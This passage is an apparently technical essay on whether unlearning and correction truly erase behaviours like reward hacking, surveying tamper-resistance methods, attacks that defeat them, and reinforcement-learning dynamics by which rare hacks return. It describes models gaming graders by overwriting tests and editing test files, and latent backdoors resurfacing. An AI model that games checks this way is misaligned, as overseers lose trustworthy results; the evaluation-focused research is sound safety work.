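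In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned models with one that had never seen the forgotten data, a comparison that language-model experiments usually lack. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then used various methods to make them forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Afterward, many of the classifiers recognized about half of these pictures, as did one retrained from scratch without them. They then trained all the classifiers further on only the remaining images. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the classifier that had never seen them stayed at about 50%.

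The test had to use unusual pictures, because a classifier could recognize them only if it had memorized something about those particular images. The unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike on typical airplanes, which any classifier that has learned what airplanes look like can recognize.

### Details that stay hidden

If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts may not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger mention this as a limitation of their test, and researchers deliberately produced something similar in a later experiment.

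In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the usual recovery in two toy problems. When they retrained a simple classifier on one of two groups of points it had unlearned, its accuracy on the other group returned to 93% of the original. The same procedure recovered 73% of the lost performance in a small transformer that predicted sequences of three symbols.

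They then divided the WMDP questions into groups A, B and C and trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn them in stages. The model first unlearned A while still training on B and C, then unlearned A and B while training on C, and finally unlearned all three. They wanted the model to suppress A through a mechanism that did not affect B and C, so that relearning C would not restore A.

With RMU, the staging had roughly this effect:

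| Retrained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary RMU | Accuracy, staged RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in C | A | 43% | 26% |
| Questions in A | C | 45% | 50% |
| Plain text for C | A | 50% | 36% |

Retraining the staged model only on questions in C left accuracy on A at 26%, about chance, which could lead a tester to conclude that A was gone. Retraining on plain text for C instead brought accuracy on A to 36%, ten points higher. Some of that text might have taught the model facts relevant to A, but the ordinary RMU model improved by only seven points. Much of the ten-point difference may therefore be knowledge that the multiple-choice retraining had not recovered.

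*Rethinking Benign Relearning* showed that the wording of the retraining data can also matter, so a tester should try several kinds of data before reporting that a detail did not come back.

### Training on some exploits and testing others

Deeb and Roger's design can be adapted to reward hacking. The experimenter teaches a model several exploits, trains it to stop using all of them, retrains it on some and tests whether it uses the rest. But learning one exploit can make a model more likely to try others, so exploits are not independent of each other in the way that separate facts are.

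EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, measured this effect in *Investigating reward hacking*, using coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of the test problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. When the prompt explicitly asked for them, both models found about 35% of the exploits.

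A follow-up, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, tracked GPT-OSS-20B during similar training on 14 exploit types. The model's use of ten other types rose from about 0.03% of attempts near the start of training to 61% later. It was slower to adopt some of the more complicated exploits, and four types that did not appear in the first few checkpoints eventually reached 44%.

Neither experiment involved a correction, and the researchers had not previously taught the models the test exploits. If a corrected model had gone from almost no hacking to 61% on exploits missing from its retraining data, a tester could easily have mistaken this for recovered memory. Comparing it with a model that was never trained on the exploits shows how much of such a rise is generalization. Both have to start from the same original model, because GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3 32B generalized so differently.

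Every problem came with a hint about how to exploit its grader, disguised as something like a log or an error message. In the follow-up, the hint contained all the information the exploit required. One of the simplest exploits was to insert a particular string as a comment. A model could copy that string from the hint without remembering it, so a test of whether models recover details that were never retaught would have to leave such hints out.

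The original model may also favor some exploits before it is taught to hack. EleutherAI's model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents explaining how to exploit these graders. Without prompting, it mainly used three types of exploit. The ordinary Qwen3-8B used the same three, in the same order of frequency, about a third as often. The documents also described more obscure exploits, but the trained model did not adopt them. If a corrected model returned to one of the three common types, that would be weak evidence that it remembered its training, since the ordinary model already favors them.

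One more comparison can separate memory of particular exploits from a general readiness to hack. Suppose the experimenter has two groups of exploits, one that tampers with tests and one that writes to files. Three models go through different first stages, receive the same correction and then retrain on test tampering alone. Their use of file exploits might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Hacks taught before the correction | File exploits used after retraining |
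|---|---|
| Test tampering and file exploits | 70% |
| Test tampering only | 58% |
| None | 50% |

The model with no earlier hacks reaches 50%, so the retraining itself accounts for that much. Earlier experience of test tampering adds eight points, probably by creating a general readiness to hack. The last 12 points come from having learned the file exploits before. The experimenter should also swap the two groups to check whether file exploits are simply easier to discover.

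During retraining, the graders must not reward file exploits. Otherwise the first exploit the model happened to try would earn a reward, and later ones could result from new learning.

### Details that would be hard to explain by generalization

A detail is strong evidence of memory if a model without that memory would almost never produce it. Here are some things the corrected coding model might do after retraining on other hacks:

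| Detail that returns | Could a never-trained model produce it? | Strength as evidence of memory |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the function run_tests | Often, if the prompt names the function | Weak |
| It edits conftest.py, a standard configuration file for Python tests | Fairly often, since many programmers know the file | Weak |
| Its fake tests print the same unusual sentence as before | Rarely, depending on the sentence | Moderate to strong |
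| It writes to zq_cache_17.txt | Almost never | Very strong |
| It adds a comment containing the same eight random letters | About once in 209 billion guesses | Very strong |

The figure for the random letters is 26⁸, the number of possible strings of eight lowercase letters. A single correct string would show that the model remembered it, as long as the string appeared nowhere in the prompt, the retraining data or the files the model could read.

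The model must first learn such a string, but it would almost never produce one by chance during reinforcement learning, so the experimenter would have to supply it in training examples or in the prompt. If the string is in the prompt, the model may copy it each time without learning it. The experimenter should therefore check, before the correction, that the model writes the string when the prompt doesn't contain it.

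Another option is to use quirks that the model develops by itself. A model that overwrites its tests thousands of times may settle on a particular variable name, file name or message, even though the grader would accept any other. Suppose ten models learn to overwrite run_tests in separate runs, and each settles on a different success message. The experimenter records the messages, corrects all ten models, and retrains them on the same examples of a different hack. If each model then returns to its own original message, neither general ability nor the shared retraining data can explain the match.

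A quirk of this kind is useful only if it is tied to the old hack. If a model also uses the same odd variable name in honest programs, the correction would not be expected to remove it, and its return is weak evidence about the hack. Hacking can also persist without the quirk. *Countdown-Code* found that models that had learned to hack on its puzzles also hacked on ordinary coding problems, but by different means. A tester who looked only for the old file name or message would miss this more general tendency to hack.

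## Training that slows relearning without erasing the behavior

Developers can train a model to relearn slowly. Slow relearning is then no longer good evidence of removal, because the training may have changed how the model learns while leaving the old behavior in its weights. Even ordinary correction can lengthen relearning time before a network's representations of a behavior decay, and researchers have since built methods that lengthen it on purpose.

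A model can be made to relearn slowly without any training. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before the rescaling by 3 leaves the network's answers unchanged. If *w* stands for those weights, then *f*(3*w*) = *f*(*w*), and the gradient at 3*w* is a third of the gradient at *w*. Each step of plain gradient descent is then a third as long, but the weights must move three times as far, so relearning in those layers takes about 9 times as many steps.

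The model has lost nothing, and multiplying the learning rate by nine restores the original speed. But a tester who tried only one learning rate could report that the correction had become nine times as durable. Rescaling slows the learning of every behavior equally, so testing an unrelated behavior would also reveal it. The published methods are more selective, which makes them more useful but harder to detect.

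### Rehearsing attacks during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wanted to protect published models from an attacker who can fine-tune them for around 500 steps. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning or refusal training. It then repeats four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would.
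2. Score the copy with a loss that is low when the attack has failed.
3. Find the change to the copy's weights that would lower this loss, and apply the same change to the original weights.
4. Train the original on harmless text, keeping its predictions accurate and its internal activations close to what they were.

If θ are the model's weights and attack(θ) are the weights after an attack, the objective is to minimize

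λ₁ · average of L_fail(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Neither term measures whether the harmful knowledge is still in the weights. Overwriting the whole model with noise would also resist tampering, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, so they need the second term to keep the model useful.

The choice of L_fail made a large difference. With a loss that rewarded high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. A relearning test that stopped early would have made this model look very durable. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

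"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different data, optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates. TAR resisted attacks of hundreds of steps far better than 12 other safeguards did, at similar levels of general knowledge. For hazardous knowledge, the paper measured accuracy on the WMDP questions after each attack. Low accuracy shows that an attack failed, but not whether TAR had removed the knowledge or only made it harder to recover.

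Later tests suggest that the knowledge was often still there. Qi and colleagues defeated two published safeguards, including TAR, just by shuffling the attacker's training data differently. The shuffled data contained the same information, so the earlier attacks must have failed partly because of the particular path training took. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known jailbreaking strategies, with no fine-tuning, to raise the success rate of attacks on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The models that complied must already have had most of the knowledge they needed, since they received no new training.

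### Maximizing the delay itself

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn relearning time into a score and then design an unlearning method to raise it. Let Φₜ be the model's error on the forgotten data after *t* passes of relearning, and Φ* the lowest error it can reach. The relearning convergence delay is

RCD = Σₜ (Φₜ − Φ*)

One measure of relearning speed is the area under the error curve. A model that gets 60% of the forgotten images wrong for ten passes and then none would score 6. In one 100-pass test of image classifiers, a network retrained without the forgotten images scored 44.91, one trained with random labels for those images scored 30.82, and one that had only continued training on the remaining images scored 4.32.

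For a simple bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the delay, measured in terms of the loss:

RCD ≤ κ · (L₀ − L*)

Here L₀ is the loss when relearning begins, L* is the lowest possible loss, and the condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the loss. Each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the excess loss (the loss above L*), so at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ of the initial excess remains after *t* steps. These maximum remaining fractions add up to κ over all steps, starting from *t* = 0. If the initial excess loss is 2, the limit is 20 when κ is 10 and 200 when κ is 100.

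A developer can therefore raise the limit by making the model worse on the forgotten data or by making the loss harder to descend, and neither requires erasing anything. Raising an upper limit doesn't guarantee a longer delay either. The method does some of both. With *c* and α as adjustable settings, each step changes the weights to

θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · noise − η ∇L_retain + *c*η ∇L_forget

The last term is gradient ascent on the forgotten data. The noise gradually moves the weights back toward a random starting point, where κ is usually higher. It probably also destroys information. With α = 0.9999, the setting for CIFAR-10, 10,000 steps of mixing reduce the original weights to 37% of their values, apart from whatever training on the remaining data restores.

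Tran and Woo also compared the models' outputs with those of a retrained network. In one experiment, they made a classifier forget 30% of its training images. The retrained network recognized 47.0% of the forgotten images, and the network treated with noise alone recognized 50.8%, compared with 60.9% after ordinary further training. The noise lowered accuracy on the remaining training images to 88.1%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained network. An attack that guesses from a model's outputs which images it trained on gave similar results for the noise-treated and retrained networks. These results make some real forgetting plausible, but they are weak evidence about what was left inside the network.

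The ranking of methods stayed much the same when Tran and Woo relearned at three different step sizes, although the smallest made some scores almost impossible to tell apart. It changed when they moved to image generators and relearned with the Adam optimizer. They added their two components to existing methods for stopping a generator from producing nude images:

| Existing method | Delay score alone | Delay score with gradient ascent and noise |
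|---|---|---|
| ESD | 538.0 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 530.4 | 506.5 |

The additions made relearning slightly faster, even though the treated generators produced fewer nude images beforehand. After relearning, all the generators made images much like the original's. Adam may not be the only cause, because the task changed along with the optimizer. But Tran and Woo suspect the optimizer, and Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can partly offset a high condition number.

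### Changing directions that relearning rarely restores

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), targets directions in which a model's activations normally vary little. Their approximate analysis of relearning explains why. If σₖ² is the variance of the activations along direction *k*, the share of the unlearning change that relearning reverses after *T* steps is roughly

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *T*)

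where *c* is a constant. Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change along a high-variance direction in ten steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 2% in the same time and need 1,000 steps to reach 90%. This part of the theory predicts a delay, not a loss.

Before unlearning, Xiao and colleagues find the directions that account for most of the variation in the model's activations on the forget set. They then remove those directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mostly pushes the activations to change along the remaining directions. This method, MCU, does little when added to RMU alone. It works best combined with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR, which filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates.

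They tested the resulting model with two attacks meant to recover cybersecurity knowledge. The first was their usual retraining on four fifths of the forgotten facts, and the second trained the model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on those facts. They measured accuracy on the remaining fifth.

| Unlearning method | Retraining on other facts | Copying the original's activations |
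|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 25.2% → 58.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 19.1% → 35.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.8% → 28.7% |

The second attack is unrealistic because it requires the original model, and someone who had that model would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. It is still a good diagnostic because it directly targets the internal changes that unlearning made. The general knowledge score also fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

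To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also removed the same number of medium-variance or random directions. Accuracy then rose by more than 17 points during retraining, compared with 5.7 points for MCU. They also got this resistance when they replaced MCU with a technique that searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Accuracy after retraining was 28.5% on the cybersecurity facts, lower than with MCU, but it was higher on the biology facts (31.4% against 26.4%).

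These tests measure more than relearning time because they check facts that were absent from the retraining data. MCU weakens this kind of test too. Xiao and colleagues argue that low-variance directions mostly carry details of individual examples, so training on some facts gives the optimizer little information about how to restore the others. If so, the other facts would stay hidden whether or not the weights still encoded them. Retraining the model on a forgotten fact and comparing it with a model that never learned that fact would help separate the two cases. Xiao and colleagues leave prompt-based attacks to future work.

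### Moving the weights far from their old values

Siddiqui and colleagues investigated why image classifiers regained the ability to classify forgotten pictures more easily after some unlearning methods than after others. The methods that were easiest to undo had generally moved the classifiers' weights the least.

They also blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured each blend's accuracy. Blends of the original and retrained networks did badly, which means a barrier of high loss separates the two. Another method, SCRUB, trains a network to give different outputs from the original's on the forgotten images. They found no such barrier for SCRUB, and it was easy to undo.

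Each of their three new methods turns one of these observations into a training goal:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the remaining images.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the remaining images while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning raises the loss halfway between the original and new weights, to create a barrier.

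The first two resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the retraining data included 100 of the 500 forgotten pictures. The third created the largest barrier but was less effective, and its weights had moved relatively little. The barrier stopped being a useful sign of resistance once a method trained for it directly. Distance could also stop being useful if a method trained for it, since multiplying the weights by 3 moves them far without erasing anything.

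The evidence of removal here is stronger than slow relearning alone, because the tests used pictures left out of the retraining data and a network that had never seen them. Adding noise to every weight is also a plausible way to destroy memorized details. But the relearning runs used a tenth of the original training's learning rate, and a higher rate might have recovered more. The methods that most resisted relearning also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

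Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR after other unlearning methods, and it added no resistance to relearning. However, they tested it on small image classifiers, and Tamirisa and colleagues had designed TAR for language models.

### A block that longer training gets around

A block can by itself make a model slow to learn a behavior, even one the model never had before. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. This normally raised the model's rate of misalignment on unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice without the wider misalignment.

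They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features, to compare the original and misaligned models. They picked 20 features that could produce misalignment when strengthened or weakened in the original model, and reduce it when pushed the other way in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features:

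L_total = L_fine-tuning + λ · L_block

The penalty L_block grows with the square of a feature's movement toward misalignment, and is zero if the feature does not move or moves the other way. After one pass through the data, a penalty strength λ of 1,000 cut misalignment to 21%. A strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

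When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested several explanations. Misalignment still returned when they froze the later layers, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the block. It disappeared when they replaced the penalized layer's activations with those of the original model during answer generation. The misalignment signal was therefore already present at that layer, probably in features outside the chosen 20. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing them as well kept misalignment consistently lower.

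This model had never been misaligned before, so the delay came from the penalty and cannot show that anything was removed. A test that ended after one pass would have missed the behavior's return. The penalty also protects a model only while the developer controls its training, because an attacker would leave it out.

### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce another network's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student does not transfer the unwanted capability, because the student starts with none of the old weights.

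Their first experiment shows that a model's outputs are weak evidence of whether a behavior was removed. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They trained a student with random starting weights the same way.

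Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle at every rate, while the fresh student learned it at about the same pace as the oracle. They found the same pattern with models meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Training the old model to copy one without the capability hid the capability but did not remove it from the weights.

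A developer who needs unlearning won't usually have an oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore trained models to unlearn the capability with three standard methods, then distilled each one into a fresh network. The students relearned the capability substantially more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model retrained without the data.

The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment. The teacher trained with RMU still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to unlearn, and only 62% of the problems it was meant to retain. A teacher trained to be as uncertain as possible about multiplication and division solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. A student can learn only from what its teacher's outputs contain, but a teacher that has not fully unlearned a capability may pass on some of it.

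Slow relearning is more convincing evidence of removal here than it is for TAR, because Lee and colleagues trained the students only to match outputs, and nothing in that objective rewarded a delay. The best students also relearned at roughly the same speed as a baseline model never trained on the behavior. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and took the fastest relearning at each point, which makes it less likely that one poorly chosen setting caused the result.

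The price is close to that of training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation, instead of starting from scratch:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβ*N*

*N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The old weights are unchanged when α = 0, and the student starts from random noise alone when α = β = 1. At the strongest setting, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would need them for all of it.

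These experiments covered a language, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, but not reward hacking. A student distilled from the corrected coding model should lack an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a file that once fooled a grader, if the teacher never reveals it. But the student would still learn to program, which is most of what it needs to overwrite a test.

### Slow relearning in animals

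Animal experiments also show that a learned response can survive even when relearning is slower than first learning. In a typical fear experiment, a rat learns that a signal such as a tone predicts a shock. The experimenter then presents the tone without the shock until the rat stops reacting to it, a procedure called extinction. Relearning afterward is often fast. But in the 1980s the psychologist Mark Bouton found that, after extensive extinction, rats could take longer to relearn the fear than rats new to the tone took to learn it, which is negative savings on Ebbinghaus's scale.

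The original fear learning had still survived. If an experimenter moves a rat out of the chamber where extinction took place, the fear can return without new shocks, an effect called renewal. Bouton proposes that extinction adds new learning, tied to the place where it happened, and leaves the old learning largely intact. In the same chamber, the new learning keeps interfering with the old and can slow the return of the fear.

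The same remedy can be applied to language models, although they learn very differently from rats. If the corrected coding model relearns slowly on prompts like those used in its correction, a tester can change the prompts and check whether the model overwrites tests before any retraining.

### Signs that a behavior was slowed and not erased

No single relearning run can distinguish a protected model from one that has lost the behavior. A tester can vary the conditions and compare the corrected model with a never-trained baseline each time:

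| What the tester changes | Sign that relearning was only slowed | What removal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, optimizer or data order | Some settings bring the behavior back much faster than the baseline learns it | The two models stay close at every setting |
| Relearning data | Another format, wording or topic brings the behavior back quickly | No kind of data helps the corrected model more than the baseline |
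| Type of attack | Prompts or changes to activations restore the behavior without retraining | Both models respond alike |
| Details left out of retraining | Old details return that the baseline doesn't produce | Neither model produces them |

The learning rate is the easiest setting to vary. Suppose the corrected coding model needs 200 steps to start overwriting tests again at the usual learning rate, and the baseline needs 90. The savings are (90 − 200) / 90, or about −1.2, which looks like strong resistance. At five times that rate, the corrected model needs 8 steps and the baseline 20, so the savings are 0.6. A tester should therefore compare the fewest steps each model needs across a range of settings, and check that the corrected model still learns an unrelated skill at a normal pace.

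TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning, so that resistance is weak evidence that the behavior was removed. The tester should include attacks that the developer neither trained against nor used to choose between versions of the model.

In these tests, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. After ten attacks fail, an eleventh could still work, especially if the first ten used similar training. But if the model recovered even one detail as arbitrary as zq_cache_17.txt without being retaught it, that would show that the correction had left the detail in the weights, even if the model relearned everything else slowly.

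## Why reinforcement learning and supervised training can give different answers

A tester can retrain the corrected coding model on examples of overwritten tests, or use reinforcement learning on new problems with a flawed grader. Every supervised example shows the model the hack. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the hack itself before the grader can reward it. A model that hacks once in 10,000 answers needs only about twice as much supervised training as one that hacks once in 100, but it may need ten to a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

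### A model with one adjustable number

The simplest case already shows the difference. Suppose the model hacks with probability *p* on every problem, and training can change only the log-odds of hacking,

*z* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A rate of 50% corresponds to *z* = 0, 1% to −4.6, and 0.01% to −9.2. How long does it take to raise the rate to 50%?

In supervised relearning every example is a hack, and training raises log *p*. The slope of log *p* with respect to *z* is 1 − *p*, so with learning rate η each step changes the log-odds by

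Δ*z* = η(1 − *p*)

While hacking is rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the log-odds rise at nearly the same speed however rare it is. They have to rise by about log(1/*p*), so the time needed grows as log(1/*p*).

For reinforcement learning, let a hack earn 1 and any other answer 0. The average reward is then *p*, and its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). Plain policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, follows that slope:

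Δ*z* = η*p*(1 − *p*)

The extra factor *p* appears because only the hacks earn a reward, and they make up a fraction *p* of the answers. A rare hack gets a tiny update, which makes it slightly more common, so the next update is slightly larger. The total time grows as 1/*p*. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, applies the same rule to any number of possible answers. The update to each answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average.

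GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which leaves

Δ*z* = η√(*p*(1 − *p*))

The time then grows as 1/√*p*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) both derive this square root as the factor that sets the size of GRPO's update on a problem.

If training is treated as continuous, the times can be worked out exactly. Let *o* = (1 − *p*)/*p* be the odds against a hack at the start. The time *t* to reach 50% is

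supervised: η*t* = 1 + log *o* − 1/*o*

plain policy gradient: η*t* = *o* + 2 log *o* − 1/*o*

GRPO: η*t* = 2(√*o* − 1/√*o*)

| Training | Time from 1%, in units of 1/η | Time from 0.01% | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.6 | 10.2 | about 2 times |
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 10,017 | about 100 times |
| GRPO | 19.7 | 200 | about 10 times |

Only the last column allows a comparison between methods, because each would have its own learning rate in practice.

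### Steps without a single hack

These formulas assume that every update reflects the exact hacking rate, but real training uses only a sample of answers. With 256 answers per step, the chance of at least one hack is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵⁶, which is 92% at a hacking rate of 1% and 2.5% at a rate of 0.01%. At the lower rate, the first hack takes about 40 steps on average to appear, a random delay that supervised relearning doesn't have. About a tenth of runs would produce a hack within four steps, and another tenth would still have none after 90.

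Small groups also weaken GRPO's advantage over plain policy gradient. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so a group with no hacks teaches it nothing about hacking. Bay and Yearick give the exact average push for a group of *G* answers. When hacks are much rarer than one per group, nearly all of that push comes from groups with a single hack, and it is roughly

Δ*z* ≈ η*p*√(*G* − 1)

This is proportional to *p* again. For groups of 16, as in Deng and colleagues' runs, summing the exact formula gives a time of about 33 from a rate of 1% and about 2,600 from 0.01%. The rarer hack therefore takes about 80 times as long, rather than the ten times predicted by the 1/√*p* law, which needs groups much larger than 1/*p*. By Bay and Yearick's approximation, a hack with a rate of 0.01% would need groups of about 12,500 answers to get 90% of the ideal push, and they note that the approximation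 is too low for rare events.

### What the simple model leaves out

In the simple model, only hacks earn a reward, but a real coding model also earns rewards for honest solutions, which compete with the hacks. Geodesic simulated a model that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could hack all of them. When hacking started out rare, the model learned the honest solutions first. With enough further training, it still turned to hacking, because only hacking could earn the remaining reward. When the simulation used small samples of answers, some runs found the hack early by luck, even from starting points that had looked safe.

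The simple model also gives every problem the same hacking rate. In practice the rate varies from problem to problem, which may be why Deng and colleagues found no reliable link between a higher starting rate and an earlier onset.

The optimizer also matters, because Adam rescales its updates. If hacks were the only source of reward, Adam would enlarge a weak gradient, and the starting rate of hacking would matter less. But it can't selectively enlarge the gradient from hacks when other problems produce stronger ones. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that even with Adam, inputs whose rewards barely vary contribute almost nothing compared with the rest of the batch. The paper names attempts to reverse a model's existing behavior as a case where this causes trouble, and retraining a corrected model to hack is such an attempt.

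Many developers also penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the formula for GRPO with this penalty includes the starting model's log-odds at every update, so a low starting rate holds the hack back throughout training.

Supervised relearning also doesn't fit the formula exactly, because an example of a hack contains a whole program, and the model may have to learn the program's style and layout as well as the decision to overwrite the tests.

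### Prime Intellect's rare words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test of how rarity affects onset. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded any story that contained a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
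|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The higher the starting frequency, the earlier the onset. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about four times as long. Between those two frequencies, the formulas above predict a slowdown of 2 times for supervised training, 5.7 for GRPO and 20 for plain policy gradient, so the observed slowdown lies between the first two predictions. Above 1%, each doubling of the frequency brought the onset forward by only three to five steps, which is closer to the logarithmic law. A rescaling optimizer could produce that pattern when little else competes for the reward.

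Prime Intellect attributes the longer times at frequencies below 1% to an early search phase, before the model has produced the word often enough to learn from it. The exact frequencies in this range are uncertain. The figures for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, and with counts that low the true order could easily be different.

The company concludes that no behavior is too rare for reinforcement learning to amplify, since even "Tuesday" was quickly becoming more common when the run ended. But at a rate of 0.16%, about 18% of 128-story batches contain the word, so the model would find it within a few steps. Qwen3-4B is in a similar position, since it starts out overwriting tests 0.09% of the time and trains on batches of 256. A correction might push the rate far lower. At 0.001%, a batch of 128 would contain a hack about once in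 780 steps. The hack could still return, but a relearning run of a few hundred steps would probably miss it.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar rise with larger models and a less artificial behavior. Fine-tuning had planted a behavior that the models showed in at most 0.2% of tests. This behavior happened to earn more reward, and after ordinary reinforcement learning the models showed it on 40% to 98% of inputs like those in training.

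Prime Intellect also found that how soon a model picks up a secretly rewarded behavior depends on the rest of the reward. In another set of runs, it gave the model a writing task with up to nine visible rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible part of the reward, which it rarely did, the word appeared in half the answers by step 38. When the model got partial credit for seven rules, which it could steadily improve on, the word took 77 steps to become that common. This is one more reason to compare models that honestly solve about the same share of problems.

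### How traits spread during training

Population genetics has an equation for the same process. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common from one generation to the next. Give each answer a score *s* for the trait, for example 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. The average level *T* of the trait then changes by

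Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain probability on average. Suppose an update makes every hack 50% more likely. The hack rate rises by 0.5 percentage points if 1% of answers are hacks, but by only 0.005 points if 0.01% are. A trait that no answer displays cannot become more common, however high a reward the grader would have given it.

The equation also applies to traits that the reward doesn't target. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The same mechanism could bring back the odd file names and messages that a corrected model once used in its hacks, even if the grader didn't reward them directly,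 as long as the model still sometimes used them in hacks that scored well.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures separately, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about how to get a high reward.

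*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, suggests a reason using a toy model. A trick that fits one grader is reinforced only on problems with that grader, but a habit of thinking about the grader can be reinforced on all of them, so success in one environment can strengthen it in others. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to become more common than the tricks. The toy model assumes that skills learned without thinking about reward don't help a model that does think about it, which the post calls unrealistic.

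If the prediction holds for corrected models, a general readiness to hack could return sooner in a developer's full training mix than in a relearning test that uses a single environment. The test could also be accurate for one specific trick but not for the readiness behind it.

### One corrected model, two verdicts

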